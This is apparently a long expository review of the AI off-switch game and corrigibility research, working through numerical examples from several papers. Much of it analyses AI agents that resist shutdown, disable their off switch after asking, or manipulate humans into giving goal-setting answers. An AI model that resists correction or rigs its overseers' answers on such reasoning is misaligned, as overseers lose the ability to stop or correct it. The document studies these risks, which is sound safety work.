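The normal distribution and the formula for mistakes simplify Theorem 2, but an actual agent might fit neither. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove both assumptions. To analyse the game with ordinary game theory, they treat a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function and so picks the worse button on purpose. They find that the agent needs to know only five things: the probability that the act is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the person chooses correctly in each case.

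An agent that would otherwise act should leave its switch alone if

P(bad) × P(she stops it | bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(she stops it | good) × average benefit

In the two-goal example, if the person errs at rate e whichever goal is right, waiting is worth 60 − 80e and acting at once is worth 40. The agent should therefore wait if she errs less than a quarter of the time.

This agent would want to bypass a nervous overseer who stops every harmful act but also more than a third of the good ones. It would tolerate a careless overseer who approves every good act and catches only one harmful act in ten, because waiting for her approval still leaves it 2 points better off than acting alone. So even if the agent waits for approval every time, its overseer may be preventing little harm.

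Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. This is a fair point about psychology, but it does not affect the calculation, because the person has only two buttons and any mistake, whatever its cause, means pressing the wrong one.

### How small an error is enough

Neth applies the point to the confident version of Rob. Suppose Alice's answer fails to match what she wants with probability ε, whether or not she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth

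0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should not defer if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. The same reasoning gives a limit for any agent that would otherwise act and faces an error rate that does not depend on what the act is worth:

highest tolerable error rate = expected harm / (expected harm + expected benefit)

The expected harm is the probability that the act is bad times the average harm if it is, and the expected benefit is the same calculation for a good act.

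| Decision | Acting without asking | Deferring to someone who never errs | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel worth −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel worth −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Two goals, wrong act −50, goal 1 at 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 25% |
| Two goals, wrong act −50, goal 1 at 0.9 | 85 | 90 | 5% |

Error rates above 1 per cent seem plausible. Neth mentions that Rob might mishear yes as no over a noisy channel, but a better microphone might fix that. It is harder to stop people from lying about what they want, sometimes to themselves, or from sending misleading signals for strategic reasons. A designer could try to make Rob assume that people never do either. But a machine with such a poor grasp of human psychology would do badly at many tasks, including the negotiation game Diplomacy, and Neth doubts that anyone would use it for anything important.

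Neth concedes that Rob reasons well if its prior is reasonable. If Rob has good grounds for confidence and Alice refuses, she may well have misspoken. But people turned to the off-switch game because they found it hard to write down the right utility function, and they hoped they wouldn't have to if the machine always deferred. If the machine defers only when its prior is suitable, someone has to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth gives the example of a machine that is confident in its plan to stop climate change and carries it out without asking, permanently turning the sky orange.

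This is a strong objection to any guarantee, but the table shows that the danger varies a great deal. An agent that takes the possible harm seriously can defer even to a very unreliable person. Suppose the two-goal agent gives goal 1 a probability of 0.9 but believes that doing A under goal 2 would score −900. The expected harm and the expected benefit are then both 90 points, so the agent should defer to anyone who is right more than half the time. The orange sky case is most dangerous when the machine underestimates how likely people are to mind, or how much it would matter if they did.

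### Learning the answer without obeying it

Confident Rob meets the conditions of Good's theorem on free information, so he never has a reason to avoid hearing what Alice thinks, as long as he can decide for himself afterwards. But deferring to her changes his options, in the theorem's terms, because he can no longer book the hotel after she has said no.

With an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing the answer and then choosing is worth 40, the same as booking at once, because Rob would book whatever she said. Neth remarks that a machine that listens and then ignores the answer is no better than one that never asks. Rob would book even after a refusal because he would still see a probability of about 0.16 that she wants the hotel. She would gain 45 on average if she did and lose only 5 if she did not, so booking would still have a positive expected value.

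Even when the person never errs, an agent can want to learn from her without wanting her to switch it off, if it has something else to do after a refusal. In the two-goal example with the harmful wrong act, an agent that proposes A and lets her switch it off can expect 60. If it could hear her refusal and stay on, it would know that goal 2 was right and do B, so it could expect 100. It would therefore rather have her refuse A and leave it on, unless she would do B herself after switching it off.

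So an agent may want to learn from people without being willing to obey them. Whether it will accept shutdown depends on what it would do if it heard their answer and were still free to choose. If it would stop anyway, it loses nothing by letting people switch it off.

### Obedience over many orders

The off-switch game ends after one answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. The person's utility is a weighted sum of an act's features. If the act is booking a hotel, these might be the hotel's price, distance from the centre and quietness. The person knows the weights. The robot doesn't, but it can infer them from her orders. She makes mistakes much as before, choosing better acts more often than worse ones.

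Milli and colleagues measure a robot's obedience by the probability that it follows an order, and its "autonomy advantage" by how much its expected utility exceeds that of a robot that always obeys. They prove that this advantage is never negative for a robot that makes the best use of its evidence. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs, and otherwise its expected utility is higher than if it always obeyed her.

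In most of their simulations, the robot chose at each step among ten actions, each described by ten features. It became less obedient as it learned how much weight the person gave each feature, until it followed an order only when the order was for the best available action. When the person made more mistakes, the robot eventually had more to gain from disobeying her, but it took longer to learn from her. This is a problem for anyone who relies on uncertainty to keep a machine obedient, because the machine becomes less uncertain as it learns.

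How the robot infers the weights also matters. A robot that uses maximum likelihood picks the weights that would have made the orders so far most probable, and ignores any prior view of what people tend to want. If the size of the weights is limited, this robot follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best. No other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights is more obedient to the first order. A wrong belief about how often the person errs can change what the theoretically best robot does, but not what the maximum-likelihood robot does.

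A worse mistake is to leave out something the person cares about. Suppose the robot's model of Alice has weights for price and distance but none for quiet. When she turns down a cheap, central hotel beside a railway line, no weights on price and distance can explain her choice, so the robot treats it as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they would have with the right model, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, and still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of the right model to make it too complex.

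They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders without question. For each one, it estimates the weights from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same act. A maximum-likelihood robot with a good model should nearly always agree with the order it has just learned from, so frequent disagreement suggests a bad model, and the robot then goes on obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. But the simulated orders all came from the same random process, so the first ten were a fair sample of the rest. The check would not catch a missing feature that began to matter only after those ten orders.

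### Telling the agent beforehand

The person in the original game can communicate only through the switch. Benavoli and colleagues let her send information about her preferences first. In their example, a robot is learning how much butter she likes in her risotto. She repeatedly tells it which of two amounts she prefers, and it uses a standard statistical method to estimate her taste for every amount. It can then make a new recipe immediately, leave the decision to her, or stay with the best recipe she knows. She sometimes confuses two recipes that she likes almost equally.

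Benavoli and colleagues reproduce the earlier results in this setting. They find that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it remains uncertain about the human's utility, and that the human has no reason to lie to the robot. They also study what changes when sending messages is a burden or when the human cannot rank some of her options.

In the risotto example, the robot can learn only so much from such messages. Comparisons show which recipe she prefers but not by how much, so, as Benavoli and colleagues point out, the robot can never recover her exact utility from them. The choice between acting and deferring depends on how large the benefit and harm would be, so some of that information has to come from the robot's prior. Even if the robot knew how she ranked every tested recipe, it might still be wrong about how much she would mind a bad new one.

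*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown command, which the person sends along with her preferences. The robot can now block its own shutdown or cause it. A well-designed robot should do neither, and should keep working well until someone gives the command. The second requirement matters because a robot that switched itself off at the first doubt would be easy to control but not very useful.

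### When each side knows something the other does not

All these results assume that the person knows at least as much about the act as the agent does. A capable agent might have read more than she has, or have sensors that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. Even though both still want the same thing and the person reasons perfectly, the agent sometimes does better by acting without asking.

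In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. An assistant has code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which one it suits. If nobody runs the code, the score is 0. If someone does, the score depends on both the computer's version and the version the code suits.

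| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the person expects (3 − 5) / 2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects 2, so she agrees. The average score is 1. The assistant can do better by running old-style code without asking and asking only about new-style code. The person gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

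The general formula for the gain from waiting explains why. When the assistant has old-style code, the person refuses only on version 1.0, where the code would have scored 3, and agrees only on version 2.0, where it does harm. Her refusal is therefore a sign that the code would work well, although she has made no mistake. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could decide correctly in all four cases, the average score would be 2, and the assistant could always defer.

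That last result holds generally. The agent can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. It never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Both claims hold even if neither of them knows the whole truth.

Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant of the example, there are three equally likely versions, and the code is of type A or type B.

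| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B. Because the assistant never asks about type A, she knows that any question concerns type B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two. The average payoff rises to 4/3, because the only outcome they now avoid is the loss of 5.

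Garber and colleagues find similar surprises when the agent knows less and when it can send short messages. In one family of examples, one extra message turns an agent that always asks into one that almost never does. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can reduce deference even when the person ignores what the agent's question implies, so these effects do not depend entirely on coordination between the two. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

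In all the examples where both sides play their best strategies, more information never lowers the score. But Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that asks less can still be a problem, because the score may not include everything the person wants. If she cares about being asked, or if the table leaves out a file she would miss, the plan with the higher average score can be worse for her, and she has no chance to stop it.

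## When the agent will resist shutdown in order to learn first

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the person who controls the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. A robot with another source of information, they write, may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from that source, and only then decide whether to act or switch itself off. The assistant with last year's diary in the drawer has a similar reason to hide until the office manager has gone and then look up the entry, because nobody will read the diary if the manager sends the assistant home.

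A fully updated agent has nothing more to learn about its goal, so it gains no information by deferring to people. In the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky argues that an agent that expects to reach this state has a reason to resist shutdown long before it gets there.

### From five policies to six

The machine in the article thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of 1/3. No single outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine also believes that people's behaviour fits the right function. If U₂ is right, for example, people left to themselves will pursue something similar, and the best outcome they can reach will be fairly good according to U₂.

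Suppose the machine starts to favour U₁ and act on it, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It believes they would not do this if U₁ were right, so it rules out U₁ and gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of 0.5 each. It can now choose among five policies.

1. Continue optimising U₁.
2. Switch to optimising U₂.
3. Switch to optimising U₃.
4. Optimise the average of U₂ and U₃.
5. Shut down and let people pursue what they value.

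The machine prefers policy 5 to the others if

0.5 × U₂(m) + 0.5 × U₃(m) < 0.5 × U₂(v₂) + 0.5 × U₃(v₃)

Here m is the outcome the machine would reach by policy 4, v₂ is the outcome people would reach if U₂ were right, and v₃ is the outcome they would reach if U₃ were right.

Suppose an act suited to one function scores 100 by that function and 0 by the others, while people would score 70 by whichever function is right. Policy 1 is worth 0, policies 2 to 4 are worth 50, and policy 5 is worth 70, so the machine shuts down. It could outperform people at any goal it was sure of, but unlike them, it has to guess the goal.

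A good compromise would remove this advantage. Arbital notes that if U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, filling half the universe with each would probably do better on average than anything people would do. But a realistic machine would consider far more than three functions, which makes a compromise harder to find and a guess less valuable. With a hundred equally likely functions, a guess is worth 1 point, so the machine would defer to anyone who could score 2.

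Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as possible about which function is right, and then optimise that function. If the machine can find the right function, this policy is worth 100, more than the 70 it expects from deferring to people. Considering a hundred functions instead of three no longer favours deference, because the number of alternatives does not matter once the evidence has singled out one function.

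The machine can start resisting interference before it has finished learning. If people can predict that it will want to run without interference once it has seen the evidence, a sufficiently capable machine can predict this too, and will act now to protect its future self from interference. Arbital concludes that such a machine will be as willing or unwilling to accept correction as one that had its final utility function from the start.

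### What staying on is worth to the two-goal agent

Suppose people are about to switch off the two-goal agent before it acts, for reasons unrelated to which goal is right. They will then pursue the right goal themselves and score 70, whichever goal it is. The wrong act scores 0, as in the original example.

| What the agent does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Prevents the shutdown and does A immediately | 60 |
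| Allows the shutdown | 70 |
| Prevents the shutdown, reads the 80% sensor and acts on it | 80 |
| The same, if preventing the shutdown loses 15 points | 65 |
| Leaves the switch alone, gets a true answer from people and acts on it | 100 |

Without a sensor, the agent allows the shutdown, because people would do better than its best guess. With the 80 per cent sensor, it prefers to stay on. The better act will be worth either about 86 or about 73, depending on which goal the sensor reports, and both are more than the 70 expected from shutdown. The agent therefore knows before it reads the sensor that it will still want to continue, although it does not yet know which act it will choose.

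An agent that must choose between allowing the shutdown and acting on the sensor should resist if the sensor is more than 70 per cent accurate. But resisting may itself lose points, because it takes effort or is harmful under both candidate goals. If resisting loses 15 points, the sensor has to be more than 85 per cent accurate. With the 80 per cent sensor, the agent gains 10 points by staying on, so it should allow the shutdown if resisting loses more than 10.

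The agent may also be able to disable the switch, read the sensor, and still hand over to people if the report makes acting look worse than shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this sequence, which makes resistance more attractive. With a 70 per cent sensor, the agent would do A after a report of goal 1, because A would then be worth about 78. After a report of goal 2, B would be worth only about 61, so the agent would shut down and leave people to score 70. This plan is worth 74.2 on average, and if resisting loses nothing, it is better than immediate shutdown for any sensor above about 61 per cent. An agent can therefore resist shutdown now even if it is willing to defer to people later.

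The decision also depends on what people would do after the shutdown. They might repair the agent and restart it. If the repaired version would score 90, the agent should allow the shutdown unless its sensor is more than 90 per cent accurate. But this holds only if the agent believes that the repaired version will pursue the right goal.

### Asking first

Resistance looks pointless if the agent can ask. A true answer is worth 100 to it, compared with 80 for the sensor, and it can get the answer without touching the switch. Similarly, the assistant who can phone the employer doesn't need to hide from the office manager, as long as the manager will let the assistant make the booking afterwards.

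Suppose people will answer truthfully but then switch the agent off anyway with probability p. Asking and leaving the switch alone is then worth 100 − 30p, which is better than the sensor unless p is above 2/3. However, the agent could do better by asking first and then disabling the switch. Once it has the answer, it expects 100 if it continues and 70 if people stop it, so disabling the switch gains 30p. If disabling it also loses 15 points, the agent will do so whenever p is above 1/2.

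Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) includes a dialogue with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its best guess is blue. People try to shut it down, arguing that they would fill the universe with good things that would at least be the right colour, whereas the machine can never be sure it has chosen correctly. The machine asks them what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

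The people in the dialogue told the machine the colour, which was the one thing they had that it needed. Their argument for shutdown was sound only while the machine had no other way to find out the colour. Refusing to answer would not have protected them for long, because the machine could have worked out the colour from their clothes and cars.

### Why hiding the goal does not help

A designer might try to remove the sixth policy by making the agent believe that it cannot learn anything more about its goal. Arbital argues that this would also remove the agent's reason to defer. The two-goal agent defers because it expects people to score 70 whichever goal is right. It must therefore believe that people would act differently under goal 1 than under goal 2, which means it could learn the goal by watching them.

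The designer could instead make the agent believe that people would take the same action under both goals, so that watching them reveals nothing about its goal. That action would have to score 70 under both goals, or the agent would have no reason to leave it to people. But a capable agent could probably take that action itself, or find a better one. If it found a compromise worth 75, it would stay on without consulting any sensor.

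The agent might also believe that what people do is unrelated to which goal is right. If people were equally likely to do A or B after a shutdown, the agent would expect them to score 50, less than the 60 it can get by doing A. An agent that can learn nothing more also behaves as if it were certain of its averaged goal, so it has the same reason to avoid shutdown as any agent with a fixed goal.

The weakest step here is the assumption that people's behaviour soon reveals their goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a machine that infers a person's goal from one of her acts. If the act is among her best options under both of two goals, the machine cannot become certain of the right one, even if she never makes a mistake. Suppose the act is her only best option under goal 1, but under goal 2 it ties with one other and she picks between them at random. If the machine starts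 with a probability of 0.6 for goal 1, seeing the shared act raises it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. If the shared act is her only best option under both goals, the probability stays at 0.6.

An agent that saw only acts of this last kind would still do better to accept shutdown. But to score 70 under either goal, people will eventually have to do something that suits one goal and not the other, which will end the ambiguity. An agent that expects to see this has a reason to stay on until then.

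### Is the agent wrong to resist?

So far, the agent's beliefs have been correct. The right goal is either goal 1 or goal 2, the sensor is 80 per cent accurate, and the agent scores 80 on average if it stays on, where people would score 70. Anyone who knew these numbers and wanted the highest score would leave the agent running. One can therefore argue that fully updated deference is not a problem, because an agent that learns the right goal is right to continue, and people who stop it are making a mistake.

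This reply assumes that somebody has already solved the problem of learning values. Arbital accepts that if designers could write down a prior that reliably led from the evidence to what people really value, they could let the machine improve itself at any speed. But people want an off switch in case the designers have not managed this. As of 2017, according to the article, nobody had proposed a formal rule of this kind that critics did not immediately refute. Uncertainty about goals may still be useful, but the argument shows that it will not make a machine accept correction when its learning rule is wrong, which is when people most need to correct it.

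Astral Codex Ten also reports a short exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell points out that "do nothing, keep observing" is an act that the robot can propose. By the reasoning of the game, the robot should let the person decide whether to allow that act, unless it already knows what she will decide. She might refuse because observing would use scarce resources, for instance, or because the robot is blocking a railway line. Russell sees no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

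This reply works if the agent takes the possible harm seriously. Suppose the two-goal agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that staying on would do enough harm to reduce its score from 80 to 0, and that people would recognise this and stop it. Letting them decide gains it 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 points on average by avoiding that harm. If staying on is harmless but they stop it anyway, it loses 10 points. It should let them decide as long as they would stop it in less than about 37 per cent of harmless cases. If it thinks the chance of harm is only one in a thousand, the limit falls to about 0.7 per cent. If it is certain that staying on is harmless, it will treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

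Russell also objects that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal like the one in the dialogue only if its designer gave zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He adds that even a prior that excludes the truth may do little harm. If optimising a slightly wrong function gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what the right one would, they would probably still get far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky instead expects any rule that people know how to write down to end far from human values, and a machine optimising the result to destroy everything people care about. He adds that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted without letting them edit it.

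Astral Codex Ten suggests that Yudkowsky is right if a machine could end up with a wrong model of human utility that nobody can correct, and that Russell is right otherwise. But the size of the error also matters. In the two-goal example, an uncorrectable error does no harm if the agent's act is still worth more than the 70 that people would achieve. However, people can't tell from the agent's resistance whether its act is really worth 99 or 5, because it calculates 80 and resists in the same way in either case.

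### When the right goal is missing from the prior

Suppose the right goal is goal 3, to which the agent assigns zero probability. Under goal 3, both A and B are worth 5. People know this and would score 70 if they switched the agent off. The agent still calculates that allowing the shutdown is worth 70 and acting on its sensor is worth 80, so it resists and scores 5 instead of 70.

More evidence cannot correct this, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by how well that goal predicts the evidence, and a probability of zero stays at zero. If people tell the agent that it has misunderstood them, it will conclude that they are confused or lying, or that what they said is evidence for goal 1 or goal 2. Once fully updated, it will be confident of one of the two wrong goals.

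Even a small probability for the right goal can make a large difference. Suppose the agent gives goal 3 a probability of ε and divides the rest between the other goals as before. Staying on is then worth

80 × (1 − ε) + 5 × ε = 80 − 75ε

This is less than 70 if ε is above about 13 per cent. Suppose people are nine times as likely to reach for the switch under goal 3 as under either of the other goals. An agent that started with a probability of 2 per cent for goal 3 would raise it to about 16 per cent when they reached for it, and would allow the shutdown. If the agent had started at zero, its probability would stay at zero however hard people tried to stop it, so it would not allow the shutdown.

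This supports Russell's advice never to rule out the true goal, but the advice is hard to follow. A designer who could describe goal 3 would already have included it. An agent that can describe it has the same reason as before to stay on, because it could find out whether goal 3 is right and then pursue it. The agent would defer only if it believed that acting on even its best conclusion from all the evidence would be worse than what people would do.

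Arbital regards this as the fundamental obstacle. An agent that sees people approaching the switch can treat this as evidence that its reasoning is wrong, but once it has updated on that evidence, it will normally trust the updated reasoning. To accept shutdown, it would need to believe that even its updated reasoning is wrong. The article compares this belief to the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus, in which Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent a person in this position, but the article leaves open whether they could help to build a machine that accepts shutdown.

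### A sign error

An agent whose prior contains the right goal can also go wrong if it misunderstands what that goal rewards. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with several small games. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In Carey's versions, a person recommends an action at each step and a robot decides whether to follow it.

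In the simplest game, a safe act is worth 1. A risky act is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on a fact that only the person knows. The robot knows these probabilities and can learn the fact from her recommendations. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky act at 54 when its true value is −50. A robot with this error prefers the risky act regardless of what the person recommends or what it learns about the fact. The error and the bad fact occur together in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No act is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose by playing, whatever she recommends.

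Carey then adds an off switch and varies how the robot treats it.

| Version of the game | What a faulty robot does when told to shut down | Best average score for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Below 0 |
| The program forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | 1.45 |
| The program forces it to obey, but it can avoid the switch beforehand | Avoids the switch | Below 0 |
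| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| Shutting down is worth as much to the robot as continuing, and avoiding the switch loses it a little | Shuts down | Above 0 |
| The same, but avoiding the switch gains it a little | Avoids the switch | Below 0 |

For the second version, Carey gives a simple strategy that averages 0.9. The person recommends the safe act and orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot follows the recommendation and scores 1, and a faulty one shuts down and scores 0. The person can raise the average to 1.45 by using this strategy only when the risky act would be harmful, and recommending the risky act when it is worth 2. The last two versions give opposite results because of a trivial difference in what the robot gains by avoiding the switch. Carey thinks a gain is as realistic as a loss,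 since a machine might find another use for the switch's parts.

The theorems about deference do not apply to these games because they require the robot to update correctly on what the person does. A faulty robot may learn the hidden fact perfectly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to do. With the same error, the two-goal agent would do worse with a better sensor. Suppose its code swaps the scores of A and B, so that it does B when it thinks goal 1 is right. With the 80 per cent sensor, it expects to score 80 but scores 20, and with a perfect sensor it expects 100 but scores 0. A better sensor would therefore give this agent a stronger reason to resist shutdown and make the result of resisting worse.

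These numbers are chosen to make the point. If the person and a working robot play the first game optimally, they expect about 1.45 points before subtracting the harm from the faulty robot. So if the possible loss were less than about 29 instead of 50, the game would be worth playing even without a switch. The examples also don't show how common such errors are, and any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly.

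But methods differ in how much programmers have to get right. Carey argues that uncertainty alone would make a robot accept shutdown only if the robot were uncertain about everything that could possibly matter. Exact reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers will need approximations, and these must be free of bugs and misunderstandings in every situation where the robot's values could go wrong. An off switch is meant for cases where other precautions have failed, so he would prefer a robot that obeyed it as long as one small, carefully checked part of its program worked, even if its prior or reward function was wrong.

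### What else deference depends on

If the agent can also learn from another source, its willingness to defer depends on facts outside its own program. A new diary, camera or internet connection can make the two-goal agent resist people it would have deferred to the day before, even though its goals and its opinion of those people have not changed. Clark describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture as well as to calibration", meaning that it depends both on which sources an agent can use and on how well its confidence matches the truth. A test of an agent that can learn only from its overseers may therefore be misleading about how the same agent would behave with internet access.

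Clark also distinguishes shutdown from attempts to change the goal. If the two-goal agent's sensor is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent would allow a shutdown, since it expects people to score 70 and itself to score 65. But it would resist if people wanted to leave it running and rewrite it to pursue goal 3, which it has ruled out, because it expects an agent pursuing goal 3 to score 5 under goals 1 and 2. Arbital makes the same point about changes to the prior. An agent that expects its prior to lead it to the right goal will resist a new prior, just as an agent with a fixed goal would resist a new goal.

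Even a fully updated agent may have a reason to accept correction if it makes mistakes. Clark notes that overseers can catch an agent's errors in pursuing a goal, as well as give it evidence about what the goal is. Suppose the agent has learned that goal 1 is right but has a 40 per cent chance of carrying out A so badly that it scores 0. Its expected score is then 60, so it should let people take over and score 70. This reason weakens as the agent becomes more competent. If its chance of failure falls below 30 per cent, it will expect to do better than people and prefer to stay on.

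An agent can know where its goal came from without becoming uncertain about it. Clark points out that a machine may understand that people gave it its goal and that they meant something different. This gives it a reason to reconsider only if its goal is defined as whatever those people intended. An assistant whose goal is to book lunch can learn that the employer wanted dinner and still book lunch. If its goal is instead to book whatever the employer wanted, it will change the booking, but it may still hide from the office manager until it has found out what the employer wanted.

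## When the agent will interfere with the source it learns from

When the employer answers the phone, the assistant can ask "Is it lunch or dinner on Friday?" or "It's lunch on Friday, isn't it?" An employer tired from travelling might say yes to the second question even if it's dinner. An agent that protects its sources has a reason to keep the employer reachable, but which question it asks depends on whether the answer reports the goal or determines it.

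In the original two-goal example, the right act scores 100 under either goal, so the agent has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Suppose instead that act B scores only 60 when goal 2 is right, and nothing else changes.

If one goal is already right and the person knows which, the agent expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 from an honest answer. If the agent gets her to say "goal 1" regardless of which is right, it learns nothing, does A, and expects 0.6 × 100 = 60. But suppose she has not decided, and whatever she names becomes the goal. If the agent doesn't influence her, she will name goal 1 with probability 0.6, so the agent again expects 84. If it induces her to name goal 1, it can do A and be certain of getting 100.

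| | Honest answer | Answer rigged to be goal 1 | Gain from rigging |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer reports the goal | 84 | 60 | −24 |
| The answer determines the goal | 84 | 100 | 16 |

The agent may not know which row applies. If d is the probability that the answer determines the goal, rigging the answer is worth 60 + 40d, so the agent should rig it if d is above 0.6. These figures assume that rigging itself loses no points. If flattery lost 20 points under either goal, the agent would leave the answer alone whichever row applied.

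### Motivated value selection

In his 2015 paper on agents that receive some of their values later, Armstrong calls this kind of steering "motivated value selection." An agent could do it by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people were tired, or using ambiguous words. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

The paper's main example comes from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent gives equal probability to two goals, one that gives a point per cake and one that gives a point per death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is correct. If it judges each result by the goal it holds at that point, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which it gives half weight, for a value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses to ask.

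An agent can go wrong here if it judges its later acts by its present, evenly divided values. It then gives the cake and the deaths half weight each, which makes asking worth only 1, so it refuses to ask. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem and warns that a designer can easily make the mistake without noticing.

In the sophisticated version, the agent weights the outcomes properly but predicts that people will answer "cake". An agent learning an ordinary fact would already have concluded from this prediction that cake was right. This agent's values change only when somebody tells it the answer, so it prefers staying ignorant, which is worth 1.5, to asking, which is worth 1. If cakes had been easier to produce than deaths, it would have schemed to be told "cake".

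Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every act the agent could take, the probability it expects to give each goal afterwards must equal the probability it gives that goal now. The two-goal agent breaks this condition when it rigs an answer that determines the goal, because rigging the answer raises the expected probability of goal 1 from 0.6 to 1.

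The condition is too weak, however. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which before it acts. It expects 1.5. If someone reliable is about to say "the correct goal is the hard one", it will end up with 1, so it would rather not hear this. Yet the remark favours neither cake nor death on average. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact h:

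expected P(goal | h) after the act = P(goal | h) now

Like Skyrms's condition, this also rules out the technician who draws a card and rewires the agent to match it.

Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful. One could instead adjust the payoffs so that the agent gains nothing from either answer, but the payoffs have to balance exactly. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) simulated an agent that runs a car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent always switched to electric cars when people pressed the button. But whenever lobbying had any effect, it gave up some production to lobby for a later press. When Holtman raised the value of an electric car after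 the press from 1 to 2, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier press.

The two-goal agent behaves the same way when the answer determines the goal. If B scores 60 under goal 2, the agent prefers the answer "goal 1", and if B scores 140, it prefers "goal 2". It is indifferent only if B scores exactly 100. Armstrong's "indifferent" agent calculates the necessary compensation when its goal changes, so nobody has to find the balance beforehand. But it will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

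### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives formal tests for an agent that learns its goal while already acting on it. The paper represents each candidate goal as a reward function, which here scores the agent's whole history from start to finish. A learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to the reward functions once that history is complete.

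A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment the agent is in, which the agent can discover but cannot choose. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and μ runs over the possible environments. The agent's acts can change what it believes about the environment, but not which reward function goes with each environment. A process is unriggable if it meets a weaker condition, that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it plans to do.

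In the paper's example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, whose answer determines the goal. A banker's career is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and a doctor's is worth 1 if medicine is.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
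| Banker or doctor, equally likely and independent for each parent | Unriggable but influenceable | Banker has an even chance whichever parent the child asks |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

The middle case fails the stricter test because the parents sometimes disagree. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact that held before the child asked could have settled the goal.

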